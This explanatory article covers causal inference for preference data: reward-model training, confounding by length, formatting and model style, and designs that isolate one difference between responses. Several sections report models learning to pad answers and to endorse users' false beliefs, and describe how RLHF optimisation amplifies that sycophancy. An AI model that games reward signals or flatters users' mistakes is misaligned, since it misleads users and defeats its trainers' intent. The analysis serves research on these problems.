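# Matched-pair and counterfactual designs for preference data

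## What is a preference comparison, and in what sense is it an experiment?

A preference comparison records a choice between two texts. A judge, either a person or a language model, reads a prompt and two responses and marks the better one. The prompt, the responses and the mark, called the label, form a preference pair. The response the judge picked is the chosen response, and the other is the rejected response. Developers train language models on such pairs after the models have learned to continue text and follow instructions. They use comparisons because a good answer is much easier to recognise than to define.

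Two responses to one prompt usually differ in many ways at once, so it is rarely clear from a label which difference caused the preference. Matched-pair and counterfactual designs are methods of building pairs whose responses differ in one known respect. Their logic comes from causal inference, the part of statistics that studies what a change causes rather than what is merely correlated with it.

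### From one pair to a trained model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates format with two answers to the question "How can I improve my sleep quality?" The first is a single 24-word sentence that recommends keeping a regular bedtime, avoiding late caffeine, and having a quiet, dark bedroom. The second is more than a hundred words long, with a title, a numbered list for tonight, a bulleted list of daily habits, and a suggestion to see a clinician if the trouble persists. Suppose a judge sees both and picks the second.

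That label is relative. As Lambert points out, the chosen response need not be correct, and a judge can rank two wrong answers. Some collection interfaces let judges grade how strongly they prefer one response. One early interface used an eight-step scale with no option for a tie, but its developers reduced the grades to a winner and a loser for training.

The next step turns many labels into a scoring rule. A reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number for a prompt and a response. Call that number r(x, y), for prompt x and response y. Training rests on the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons in general. It sets the probability that a judge prefers response A to response B at

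P(A beats B | x) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The logistic function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of two points 88%. Training adjusts the reward model so that the observed labels become probable, which means minimising, over all pairs, the loss

−log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)).

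If the reward model already scores the long sleep answer two points higher, the loss is 0.13 and the pair changes the model little. If it scores the long answer two points lower, the loss is 2.13 and the correction is large. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) describes the procedure as logistic regression on score differences. This description helps show the danger, since a regression can use any feature that predicts the label.

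The last step is to train the policy, the language model that people will use. The policy generates responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning shifts the policy toward high-scoring responses, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the separate reward model. It scores each response by the log of the ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under the starting model, multiplied by a constant. Training on the same pairs with the same loss then raises the odds of the chosen response over the rejected one, relative to the starting model.

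By either route, the sleep pair can affect how the policy answers questions on unrelated topics, such as tax returns and chest pain. Those answers depend partly on whether training tied the label to the practical detail in the long answer or to the numbered list.

### The comparison as an experiment

What earned the label is a causal question, which a medical example can illustrate. A patient with kidney stones can have open surgery or a smaller puncture procedure, so each patient has two potential outcomes, one for each treatment. The difference between them is the effect of the treatment on that patient. Nobody observes this difference, because only one of the outcomes happens and the other remains counterfactual. Researchers can at best hope to estimate the average treatment effect, which is the mean of these differences over all patients.

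A plain comparison of success rates, the obvious estimate, can make the better treatment look worse. In data from 1986 that the textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) works through, open surgery succeeded in 78% of cases and the puncture in 83%. Yet surgery did better both among patients with small stones (93% to 87%) and among patients with large stones (73% to 69%). Large stones are harder to treat, and doctors had used surgery on 77% of the patients with large stones but only 24% of those with small ones. Stone size is a confounder because it influenced both the treatment and the outcome. The review *Text and Causal Inference* (2020) calls a plain difference in group means "naive" for this reason.

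If we weight the two gaps by the number of patients in each group, surgery leads by about 5 points, provided that stone size was the only confounder. Random assignment would have made that assumption unnecessary. When a coin flip decides who has surgery, large stones are split about equally between the two treatments, and so are any factors that weren't recorded.

*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) applies this scheme to preference data, with the text the judge sees as the treatment and the label as the outcome. Strictly, the treatment is the whole display, including the prompt and both responses, and each judge has a potential label for every possible display. It is simpler to hold the prompt and the short sleep answer fixed and think of the other response as the treatment. The judge picked the long answer with lists but never saw the same advice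 in plain paragraphs. Whether that version would also have won is the missing counterfactual, and without it we can't say that the lists caused the judge's choice. The average treatment effect of lists is the mean change in the outcome, across prompts and judges, from adding lists and changing nothing else.

A confound here is anything that mixes another influence into the apparent effect of the lists. It may be another difference between the responses, such as length, or a common cause, such as a judge's expertise, which can affect both the questions the judge asks and the answers the judge likes.

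We can learn less from randomisation here than in medicine. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar regard random allocation of prompts and responses across a representative population as the gold standard, and it does break the link between who the judge is and what the judge sees. But it assigns each response as a whole. The long answer differs in its lists, its length and its tip about morning light, and random allocation reveals only their combined effect. Measuring the effect of lists alone requires varying them separately.

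### What pairing already achieves

Pairing does remove one large source of confounding. Surgery and puncture went to different patients, whereas the two responses in a pair answer the same prompt and face the same judge. Only the score difference enters the Bradley-Terry formula, so any amount c(x) that the prompt adds to both scores disappears:

(r(x, A) + c(x)) − (r(x, B) + c(x)) = r(x, A) − r(x, B).

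If every answer to a question about sleep gets three extra points because such questions are easy, scores of 4.2 and 3.2 lead to the same prediction as scores of 1.2 and 0.2, because the difference is still 1. A judge's generosity also cancels if it raises both scores equally. Zhao shows that the same cancellation makes DPO workable. Its derivation contains a sum over every possible response to the prompt, which nobody could compute, but the sum disappears when one score is subtracted from the other. The cancellation also means that scores have no fixed zero, so a sleep answer that scores 4 is not necessarily better than a poem that scores 2.

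All this holds only for effects that add equally to both scores, and Kobalczyk and van der Schaar think that the effects of prompts are rarely so simple. In their example, the ideal summary is more concise than the ideal piece of creative writing, so the same cut in length can improve a summary but make a piece of creative writing worse. The effect of a difference in length therefore depends on the task, and subtracting one score from the other doesn't remove that part of the prompt's influence.

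### What pairing leaves open

Every difference between the two responses survives as well. Suppose, for simplicity, that the score is a weighted sum of features. The gap for the sleep pair is then

w₁ × (difference in advice) + w₂ × (difference in length) + w₃ × (difference in lists),

and the label is evidence only about the total. Zhao gives a medical case in which the chosen answer is more cautious and the rejected one is shorter but lacks a critical caveat. One cannot work out from that label how much the judge valued caution and how much brevity. More pairs help if the features vary independently, because some long answers will then lose and some answers without lists will win. They help much less if the features travel together.

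Some ways of producing pairs can make style differ systematically between chosen and rejected responses. In delta learning, a large model writes every chosen response and a small model writes every rejected one, without a judge. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, calculated how accurately one could guess the label in such pairs from a single feature of style. The accuracy is one half plus half the gap between the rates at which the two models show the feature. If the large model used headings in 80% of its responses and the small one in 30%, picking the response with headings, and guessing at random when both or neither had them, would be right 75% of the time. Collecting more pairs from the same two models would not lower that figure.

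Olmo 3, an openly documented language model, was trained partly on pairs of this kind. Some differences between the chosen and rejected responses are easy to measure. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), before filtering, a fifth of the delta-learning pairs had a chosen response at least 564 tokens (word pieces) longer than the rejected one. Other differences can't be seen in any single pair. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), Blank, Ying and colleagues measured how often a model gives up a correct answer when the user objects. The rate was about 12% before preference training. Training on the delta-learning pairs raised it to 35%, and training on the same pairs with the labels reversed lowered it to 0.6%.

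Hardly any of the training pairs resemble the test. Blank and colleagues found only 11 pairs, among roughly 260,000 in the full data set, in which a user makes a factual correction, and in those both responses comply with the user. But the large model that wrote the chosen responses was 22.5 times as likely to give in to users as the small one. Since the two runs differed only in the direction of the labels, the labels must account for the gap between 35% and 0.6%. Reversing the labels cannot show which traits of the text transmitted the tendency.

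### Three designs for narrowing the difference

Developers can know in advance why one response will be labeled better and still fail to isolate that reason. Lambert describes pairs that developers build automatically. For example, a model writes one short poem about a goldfish with the instruction that every sentence start with the letter g, and another without that instruction. The first becomes the chosen response by construction, so the target attribute, meaning the property that the developers want the comparison to teach, is clear. But the two poems share almost no wording, and Lambert remarks that the second is also of lower quality, so training on the pair could reward following the instruction or writing better verse.

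In a cleaner pair, the responses would differ only in the target attribute. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar define the quantity such pairs would measure as the probability that a response with a feature beats one without it when all their other features match, averaged over those other features. A value of one half means that the feature makes no difference on average. Researchers try to approximate such pairs in three ways.

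| Design | What varies | What stays fixed | Who makes the change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Matched sampling | The target attribute, along with anything that nobody measured | The features on which the researcher matched, such as length | Nobody: the researcher selects from existing responses |
| Counterfactual rewrite | The target attribute, along with anything the model alters unasked | Everything else, in intention | A language model, on instruction |
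| Controlled edit | The words or marks that the edit touches | The rest of the text, exactly | A person or a program |

For the sleep question, a researcher using matched sampling would collect many answers and pick two of about the same length, one with lists and one without. For a counterfactual rewrite, the researcher would instruct a model to turn the long answer into paragraphs and keep all of its advice. For a controlled edit, a short program could delete only the list markers.

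Controlled edits have a well-known precedent in the study of hiring, which *A First Course in Causal Inference* also covers. The economists Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago newspapers with fictitious résumés, to which they had randomly assigned Black-sounding or white-sounding names. Employers called back 6.45% of the résumés with Black-sounding names and 9.65% of those with white-sounding names. The random assignment supports a causal reading of the gap. Critics can still object that the experiment measured the effect of perceived race, which may differ from the effect of race itself. The same objection applies to the sleep answer. Deleting the list markers would test the effect of the markers, but a judge who likes well-organised answers may care about much more than the markers.

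## How does an accidental difference between responses become a learned preference?

A reward model can learn to favour long answers even if the judges it learns from don't care about length. This happens when better answers tend to be longer and length is easier for the model to detect than quality. Both conditions are common. Counting the words in the two sleep answers is easy, but judging which gives sounder advice requires knowledge of sleep, and reward models capture such knowledge unevenly.

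### A regression with one real cause

Suppose that for each pair in a large set, Q is how much better response A is than response B, and L is how much longer it is. Both are rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, and the correlation between them is ρ. The judges respond only to quality, so the strength of their preference for A equals Q, and the true effect of length is zero.

The learner has to predict that preference without seeing Q. It has an exact count of length and a noisy reading of quality, R = Q + noise, where the noise has variance s² and is unrelated to Q and L. It fits the rule

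predicted preference = a·R + b·L.

If the reading were perfect, the fit would give a = 1 and b = 0. To see what noise does, we can build the best prediction in two steps. Length on its own suggests a quality of ρL, and quality varies around that guess with variance 1 − ρ². The reading then corrects the guess. But the gap between reading and guess, R − ρL, has variance 1 − ρ² + s², and the s² is only noise, so the learner should move just part of the way:

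a = (1 − ρ²) / (1 − ρ² + s²).

The prediction is therefore ρL + a(R − ρL), and collecting the terms in L gives

b = ρ(1 − a) = ρs² / (1 − ρ² + s²).

With a correlation of 0.5 and a noise variance of 1, the weight on length is 0.5/1.75, or about 0.29, although length has no effect on any judge. The weight on quality falls to 0.43.

| Correlation of length with quality | Noise variance | Weight on the quality reading | Weight on length |
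| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.26 | 0.59 |

The learner's measure of quality is noisy, so the learner gives it less weight. The down-weighted measure misses some of the real variation in quality, and length predicts part of what is missing. The learner measures length without error, so it does not discount length in the same way. A cause that is hard to measure therefore loses weight to easily measured features that correlate with it, and if the measurement is noisy enough, the correlated feature gets the larger weight. If length and quality are uncorrelated, length gains no weight this way, however noisy the measure of quality is.

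A reward model minimises the Bradley-Terry logistic loss instead of fitting a straight line. This changes the size of the two weights but, if the differences are normally distributed, not their ratio.

More data does not reduce the bias, because the formula does not include sample size. *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) likewise reports that controlling for a noisy measurement in neural networks removed only part of the bias, and the rest remained as the sample grew. Cleaner labels don't help either. *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values II* (2025) explains that errors in the outcome only scatter the predictions, whereas errors in the input shrink the weight on that input, even with perfect labels and balanced data.

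A model can also learn to favor length without noise, because many machine learning methods discourage large weights. With a penalty on squared weights, the regression above gives length a positive weight even when s² = 0, since two moderate weights incur a smaller penalty than one large one. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) relates a model's reliance on a spurious feature to the strength of this penalty and the covariance of the data. It also shows that a simple stand-in for large neural networks behaves like a linear regression with such a penalty built in.

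The fitted rule is sensible for predicting labels. Longer answers in the data are better on average, so a learner that measures quality poorly predicts the labels more accurately by using length. The rule becomes a problem when a policy acts on the scores. Padding its answers by three standard deviations raises its reward by 0.86, as much as improving their quality by two standard deviations, even though the judges would have given no credit for the padding.

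### Where the correlations come from

One source of accidental differences is which models wrote the responses. Delta learning is the extreme case, but a stronger model's style can also predict the label when people do the judging. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) studied PRISM, a collection of about 58,000 human preference pairs with responses from 21 models. They trained the same small reward model 25 times on different subsets, so that each pair was in the training data 20 times and held out five times. They then compared the probability the reward model gave to the human's choice when the pair was in the training data and when it was held out. If the model gets a pair right only after training on it, the pair probably breaks some general rule the model has learned elsewhere.

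Apart from the strength of the user's preference, the best predictor of this memorisation was which models had written the two responses. The reward models weren't given this information, so they must have inferred it from style. They performed substantially worse on unseen pairs in which a generally unpopular model had written the better answer. Verhoeven and colleagues warn that these are associations, and five held-out runs per pair is not many, though a smaller-scale rerun with a larger model led to the same conclusions.

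They also analysed a second collection in which one model wrote all the candidates for a given turn, so model identity could not be a cue. This collection had a different artefact. The reward models did badly on unseen pairs from a group of less educated users, nearly all of whom had joined in a separate wave of recruitment.

Formatting habits are a second source. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, counted patterns in several preference data sets. In conversations that people had judged on a public comparison site, lists appeared in 39% of preferred responses and 32% of rejected ones. In data that GPT-4 had judged, bold text appeared in 43% of preferred responses and 17% of rejected ones. The judges may have liked the formatting, or better models may have happened to use more of it. To separate these explanations, Zhang and colleagues removed a pattern from responses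 that contained it and asked GPT-4 Turbo to compare the two versions. The version with bold text won 89.5% of the time, counting ties as half a win, and the version with a list won 75.75%. For this judge, the formatting itself accounted for a good part of the preference.

Judges also take shortcuts. Checking a medical answer line by line is slow, so they may assume that an answer that looks thorough is thorough. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) analysed 26,804 blinded comparisons by more than 736 clinicians, who also rated responses for accuracy and harmlessness. The winning answers were systematically longer, but clinicians gave a failing mark for harmlessness to about 50% of long responses, compared with 23% of short ones.

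The gap in failure rates doesn't show that length makes an answer dangerous, because hard cases may both call for long answers and produce more errors, and the models did not all face the same mix of cases. A better test uses the 5,168 comparisons with complete ratings. Elhassan and colleagues predicted the clinicians' votes once from the safety ratings and once from length, clarity and completeness. On a scale of fit from 0 to 1, the safety ratings reached 0.55 and the surface features 0.59, but the full set of features reached only 0.73. The two groups therefore largely explain the same votes, so we can't tell from these data which of them influenced the clinicians. Clarity and completeness may not even be surface features, since a patient might reasonably want both. Clinicians voted for an answer they had rated as more harmful in only 4% of comparisons. In another 42%, they had rated the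 two answers equally harmless, so something else must have decided the vote.

Raters may rely less on shortcuts when asked more specific questions. Zhang and colleagues found smaller format gaps in UltraFeedback, a data set in which GPT-4 scored helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction-following separately. They suspect the separate scoring is the reason.

Raters' preference for agreement is different from an accidental difference because the raters do reward the unwanted feature. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* reports that a response in existing preference data is more likely to be preferred if it matches the user's views. Both people and preference models sometimes chose a convincingly written but sycophantic answer over a correct one. A reward model trained on such labels would keep this bias however accurately it measured quality, because it has to reproduce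 the bias to predict the labels well.

### How strongly reward models pick them up

The classic evidence concerns length. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on three data sets: web questions with human labels, technical questions ranked by upvotes, and synthetic dialogues. In each set, the longer response won only slightly more often than the shorter one. Yet the correlation between a response's length and the score the reward model gave it was 0.72 on the web questions, 0.55 on the technical questions and 0.67 on the dialogues.

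Singhal and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train 7-billion-parameter policies on these scores. On the web questions, the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens. To find out how much of the gain in reward came from length, they sorted answers by length into bins 20 tokens wide and compared the old and new policies within each bin. Improvement within bins accounted for 2% of the gain on the web questions, 27% on the dialogues and 53% on the technical questions, where answers had little room to grow because they were already near the length limit.

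Singhal and colleagues also replaced the reward model with a reward based only on closeness to a longer target length. On the web questions, the resulting policy beat the starting model in 56% of comparisons, against 58% for the policy trained on the learned reward. On the dialogues, it won 64%, against 63%. Language models judged the comparisons and may favour length, but that can't fully explain the results. Picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model won only 48% on the web questions, even though those answers were longer than the length-trained policy's. They suggest that the penalty for straying from the starting model ruled out repetitive padding and pushed the policy toward more descriptive answers.

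Balancing the web questions so that longer and shorter answers won equally often removed the correlation between score and length, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely above chance. The regression would predict this result if the model's estimate of quality was very noisy and it had relied on length to compensate. On the synthetic dialogues, balancing hardly reduced the correlation.

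Later reward models are much stronger but still have the problem. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five high-quality ones and found that biases toward length, sycophancy and overconfidence persist, and also found a bias toward the styles of particular models. Verhoeven and colleagues found that their reward models did well on unseen pairs when the longer answer was preferred, but had to memorise the pairs in which a brief answer, sometimes a single word, was preferred.

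Training on preference pairs can also reduce the weight a reward model gives to a spurious feature. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 mark every response in a public set of 160,800 pairs for two target features, helpfulness and harmlessness, and 17 "spoiler" features such as eloquence and positive sentiment. They then regressed a reward model's scores on these marks, before and after the model was trained on the pairs. The weight on harmlessness, which the developers had meant to teach, rose from −0.85 to 2.09, while the weight on eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81.

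Eloquence still kept a substantial weight, but the regression can't establish that the reward model responds to eloquence itself. GPT-4's helpfulness scores are a noisy measure of quality, so the regression may have attributed some of the effect of real helpfulness to eloquence, which is the same kind of error the method is meant to detect. Revel and colleagues report that GPT-4 detected no difference in the target features in 73% of pairs, which suggests that there was little signal for it to detect.

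They also used a language model to change the tone of 1% of the pairs while trying to preserve the meaning, and the reward model's agreement with the human labels dropped from 74% to 71%. Of the features they tested, only sentiment had a statistically significant effect. When the rewrite made a chosen response less positive, the odds that the reward model would switch to preferring the rejected response rose by 13%.

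### How little data is enough

The studies so far observed correlations already in the data, but Zhang and colleagues introduced one themselves. They started with pairs from UltraFeedback that had a clear gap in quality, deleted every sample containing a list, and trained a reward model on the rest. When they gave it two versions of an answer that differed only in the list, the version with the list won 51% of the time. Then they added training pairs in which the chosen response had a list and the rejected response was the same text without it. The list's win rate rose to 71.5% when these pairs made up 0.14% of the data, and to 77.5% at 0.7%. For bold text, adding 0.7% raised the win rate from 57.5% to 88%.

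These percentages make reward models look more fragile than they are. Zhang and colleagues had removed all other lists from the data, so the planted pairs were under 1% of the total but the only evidence about lists that the model received. The two responses in a planted pair were also otherwise the same, so no difference in quality could explain the label. In ordinary data, responses with lists would sometimes be rejected, and a few hundred biased pairs would presumably matter less. The experiment still shows that how consistently a feature predicts the label where it appears matters much more than how often it appears.

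The 57.5% for bold text is odd, since the model's preference data contained no bold text. With 200 test pairs it may be partly chance, but the model may also have inherited a preference from the language model it was built from. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) found this kind of inheritance in ten openly available reward models. Those built on Llama favoured words related to agency, while those built on Gemma favoured words related to communion. Removing a correlation from the preference pairs therefore can't guarantee that the reward model will have no preference for or against the feature.

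An even more tightly controlled experiment used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate given answers and no response is labelled better than another. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request*, prepared 7,377 solutions to school mathematics problems in two versions that were identical byte for byte except for the marker around the final answer. One version put four hash signs before the answer, and the other put it in a box. The prompts did not mention a format.

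Chang and colleagues measured the model's preference between the two formats as its accuracy when asked for the hash format minus its accuracy when asked for the box, reading each answer in the requested format. The untrained model scored −55.9 percentage points, a strong preference for the box. Training on the hash version moved the score to +53.5, while training on the boxed version left it at −55.4. Across three repetitions, the difference between the two versions varied by only one point. Only the marker differed between the versions, so it must have caused the reversal. The training did not improve the model's mathematics, since accuracy under a more lenient reading of the answers fell from 70% to about 55% with either version. This is good evidence that a model can acquire a strong preference from a few characters. It is weaker evidence about confounding, because the marker was in every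 target and had no competing cause to displace.

### How optimisation amplifies a small tilt

A reward model's bias matters mainly because policies often amplify it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains why this happens with sycophancy, which it defines as endorsing a false belief that the user has expressed or implied. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training on human preferences.

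In theory, training a policy with a penalty for moving away from the starting model multiplies the probability of each response by e^(βr), where r is the response's score and β is the strength of optimisation, and rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Suppose a prompt contains a mistake, the starting model endorses it in 30% of its answers and corrects it in the rest, and each endorsement scores one point more than each correction. With β = 1, the share of endorsements rises to 0.3e / (0.3e + 0.7), or about 54%. With β = 2, it rises to 76%. If corrections scored one point more instead, the share would fall to 14% at β = 1.

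Endorsement becomes more common exactly when the average of e^(βr) is higher among endorsing answers than among correcting ones. Under light optimisation, this means that endorsing answers have the higher average score. Under heavy optimisation, a few endorsements with very high scores can make endorsement more common even if the typical endorsement scores poorly. If the starting model almost never endorses the mistake, there is little to amplify.

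To find where a gap in scores would come from, Shapira and colleagues assume a reward model with unlimited data and capacity. This excludes the noisy reading of the regression above, so any bias must come from the judges. Only comparisons between an endorsement and a correction can create the gap. For each of these comparisons, they take the log-odds that judges prefer the endorsement, then average the results. If the Bradley-Terry model describes the judges correctly, endorsements get the higher average score exactly when this average is positive. If it describes them only roughly, the average has to exceed a margin that depends on the error.

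The side with the higher average score can still lose most comparisons. Suppose judges compare one endorsement with ten corrections. The endorsement has a 60% chance of beating each of the first nine, but the tenth is so clear that the endorsement beats it only 1% of the time. The endorsement wins 54% of comparisons overall, but the tenth correction pulls its average log-odds down to (9 × 0.41 − 4.60)/10, or about −0.09, so the corrections have the higher average score.

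Shapira and colleagues suggest that judges might lean toward endorsement because agreement can feel supportive or because they share the user's mistake. The researchers conjecture that the lean is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the responses, but do not test this.

Researchers tested whether reward models give higher scores to answers that endorse a user's wrong belief, as predicted. They added a wrong belief to each of a set of factual questions, generated 64 endorsing and 64 correcting answers per question, and scored them with public reward models. The endorsing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. The correcting answers scored higher on the rest, so amplification is a risk on particular prompts and not a general law. The two groups of answers came from a model given opposite instructions and may also have differed in tone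 or length, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of agreement.

It did, however, predict the effect of optimisation. Shapira and colleagues used best-of-N selection, which samples N answers and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. As N grew, the rate of sycophancy rose on prompts with a tilt toward endorsement and fell on prompts with the opposite tilt.

This argument applies to any feature that the reward model overvalues, whether because of a biased judge or a noisy reading of quality, because the argument's first step takes the scores as given. For example, Zhang and colleagues used their reward models to label a policy's own answers, then trained the policy on those labels with DPO. The policy used more lists and bold text than before, even when they had removed those patterns from the reward model's training data. Repeating the cycle, with fresh answers from the updated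 policy each time, increased the bias using fewer prompts. One round on 20,000 prompts produced about as much bias as a single pass over 60,000, and further rounds added more.

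## What must be true before a preference label shows cause and effect?

A reward model learns which answers judges preferred among those they saw. Training a policy on its scores also requires predicting which answers judges would prefer if the policy wrote differently. That is a causal question, and Kobalczyk and van der Schaar work out what must be true before we can answer it from the labels.

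### From a frequency to an effect

Let L(x; y, y′) be the label a judge would give after reading prompt x with responses y and y′, where 1 means the judge prefers y. We want its average over all judges, E[L(x; y, y′)]. The data contain only the average label among the judges who saw this prompt and these responses. We need three assumptions to treat the two averages as equal.

Consistency means that the recorded label is the judge's potential label for the display as described. It fails if the description leaves out something that affects the choice. For instance, if judges tend to favour the response on the left, "y against y′" describes two different displays. Unconfoundedness means that which display a judge sees is unrelated to how that judge would label any display. It concerns who judges which texts, not what the texts contain. Positivity means every display has some chance of occurring.

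The proof then takes two steps:

Let L(x; y, y′) be the label an annotator would give if shown prompt x with responses y and y′, and let L be the label recorded for the comparison actually shown, (X, Y, Y′). The average recorded label for a comparison measures the effect of showing it if both of these equalities hold:

E[L(x; y, y′)] = E[L(x; y, y′) | X = x, Y = y, Y′ = y′] = E[L | X = x, Y = y, Y′ = y′].

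The first equality holds if the choice of which comparison to show is independent of the label it would receive, as when comparisons are assigned to annotators at random. The second holds if the recorded label is the one the annotator would give to the comparison shown.

The first step follows from unconfoundedness, which means the judges who saw the display are no different from the rest, and positivity, which ensures that some judges saw it. The second step follows from consistency, which means the label recorded for those judges is their potential label.

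If the Bradley-Terry model is also right, the share p of judges who prefer y gives the difference in reward:

r(x, y) − r(x, y′) = log(p / (1 − p)).

If 73% of judges prefer the long sleep answer, it scores one point more than the short one. The labels determine only this difference, because scores have no fixed zero. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that the data identify score differences only for the comparisons they cover.

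A difference in reward may still not reflect a difference in what judges value. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves that comparison labels alone cannot separate reward from attention and default habits. Log-odds of 1 might come from a one-point gap that judges fully noticed, a two-point gap they half noticed, or no gap and a habit of picking the longer answer. Collecting more labels of the same kind or training a larger reward model would not distinguish these cases.

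### From texts to features

Raw text cannot realistically satisfy positivity. The number of possible displays is practically endless, and a typical data set contains each of its displays once, labelled by one person. The average label for an exact pair of texts is therefore a single 0 or 1, and a new pair has no label.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore replace texts with latent features, the properties of a text that affect how a judge values it. Some belong to the prompt alone, such as its topic. Others belong to the response as an answer to that prompt, such as correctness, and this group also includes style and length. Two assumptions about features take over from positivity of texts. Latent sufficiency means that the features capture everything in the text that affects the reward. Latent positivity, or latent overlap, means that every combination of prompt features z₀ with response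 features z and z′ can occur. Together with consistency and unconfoundedness, they give

E[L(x; y, y′)] = E[L | prompt features = z₀, response features = z and z′].

We can now predict the label of an unseen answer about jet lag from the labels of other answers that are equally correct, complete, long and full of lists, provided that the features of the prompts and the competing answers match too. This requirement is much weaker but still demanding, because one yes-or-no feature for the prompt and ten for each response give 2 × 2¹⁰ × 2¹⁰ combinations, or about 2.1 million. A reward model can make predictions for combinations with no data only by assuming a simpler pattern, such as that each feature adds a fixed amount to the score.

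The result also takes the list of features as given. In practice, researchers have to find the features, and leaving out a real cause biases the estimates for any features correlated with it. Egami, Fong and colleagues (2022), in *How to make causal inferences using texts*, show that learning the features from the data can introduce overfitting or a new identification problem. One safeguard is to discover the features in one part of the sample and estimate their effects in the other. Imai and Nakamura (2024), in *Causal Representation Learning with Generative Artificial Intelligence*, instead use a generative model to help estimate what to adjust for, and test this approach in simulations based on profiles of political candidates.

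The assumptions are sufficient but not strictly necessary. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note that weaker ones may be enough when data come from several environments.

### Features that nearly always agree

Two features can technically satisfy latent positivity and still be so strongly correlated that few pairs help separate their effects. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested how much this matters using UltraFeedback's scores for truthfulness and instruction-following. They generated new labels from a rule that weighted truthfulness at one quarter and instruction-following at three quarters, so they knew the true causes. They drew four training sets of 15,000 pairs, with correlations between the two score differences ranging from 0 to 0.9. The reward models received the texts and labels but not the scores.

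One test set resembled the training data. The other contained only conflicting pairs, in which one response was more truthful and the other followed instructions better.

| Correlation in training | Accuracy on similar pairs | Accuracy on conflicting pairs | Expected share of conflicting pairs in training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 69.3% | 64.5% | 50% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% | 40% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% | 30% |
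| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% | 14% |

The last column follows from their formula for normally distributed differences, ½ − arcsin(ρ)/π, and explains most of the pattern in the table. When one response is better on both counts, any positive weights predict the same label, so the pair doesn't help estimate how large each weight should be. Only conflicting pairs help, and there are few of them at a correlation of 0.9.

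The gap of almost five points in the first row can't be due to correlation, because the correlation there was zero. Conflicting pairs are probably harder because the two differences partly cancel. Correlation accounts for the further fall from 64.5% to 57.8%. Accuracy on similar pairs fell by less than two points, so a developer who tested only on the usual held-out data would hardly notice. The row for 0.6 is close to ordinary practice, since the correlation across UltraFeedback is 0.63.

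Kobalczyk and van der Schaar attribute the loss to a shortage of informative data and hold that unlimited data would eliminate it. The experiment can't confirm this because it used only one training set size.

The labels followed the rule exactly, except for ties, which were decided by coin flips. The best accuracy was still 69%, so the models probably detected the two features poorly. In the regression with a noisy measure of quality, that kind of error left a bias that more data did not remove. Repeating the experiment with larger training sets would show which explanation matters more.

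### When the judge also wrote the prompt

Much preference data comes from people who type a question, receive two answers and pick one. The person who labels the answers also wrote the question that produced them, which threatens unconfoundedness. In Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's example, medical experts ask about niche topics, receive answers full of jargon and like them. Laypeople ask other questions and might prefer plainer answers.

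An invented example shows how large the problem can be. Suppose that 80% of experts and 30% of laypeople would prefer the technical answer to a niche question, and that experts write 90% of such questions but make up only 20% of users. The technical answer wins 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 30% = 75% of the recorded comparisons, but it would win only 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 30% = 40% if randomly chosen users judged it. The 75% figure is right for a policy that will serve the same people asking the same questions, but it is misleading if laypeople start asking more niche questions or if the reward model applies the preference for jargon to other topics.

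The standard remedy is to estimate preferences separately for each kind of user. This requires overlap within each group, so some laypeople must have judged answers to niche questions. Randomly assigning prompts to users would remove the confounding, but experts and laypeople would still disagree, so a single average could represent neither group well.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar simulated the problem with HH-RLHF, a public data set in which some prompts are for judging helpfulness and others for judging harmlessness. They used an augmented version that adds synthetic labels for the opposite objective, so each pair has a label for both. This let them vary how often a judge's objective matched the type of prompt, from 50% of training pairs (equivalent to random assignment) to 100% (as in the original data).

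They compared three reward models, all of which were given the judge's objective. The base model takes the objective as one more input. The multi-head model first computes a shared description of the prompt and response, then passes it to one of two scoring heads, one for each objective. The adversarial model adds a second network that predicts the objective from the shared description. The description is trained to make this prediction fail, which should remove the prompt type while keeping what the two heads need.

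The table gives accuracy on mismatched cases, such as a harmlessness judgement on a prompt from the helpfulness subset.

| Training pairs with matching objective | Base | Multi-head | Adversarial |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% |
| 80% | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% |
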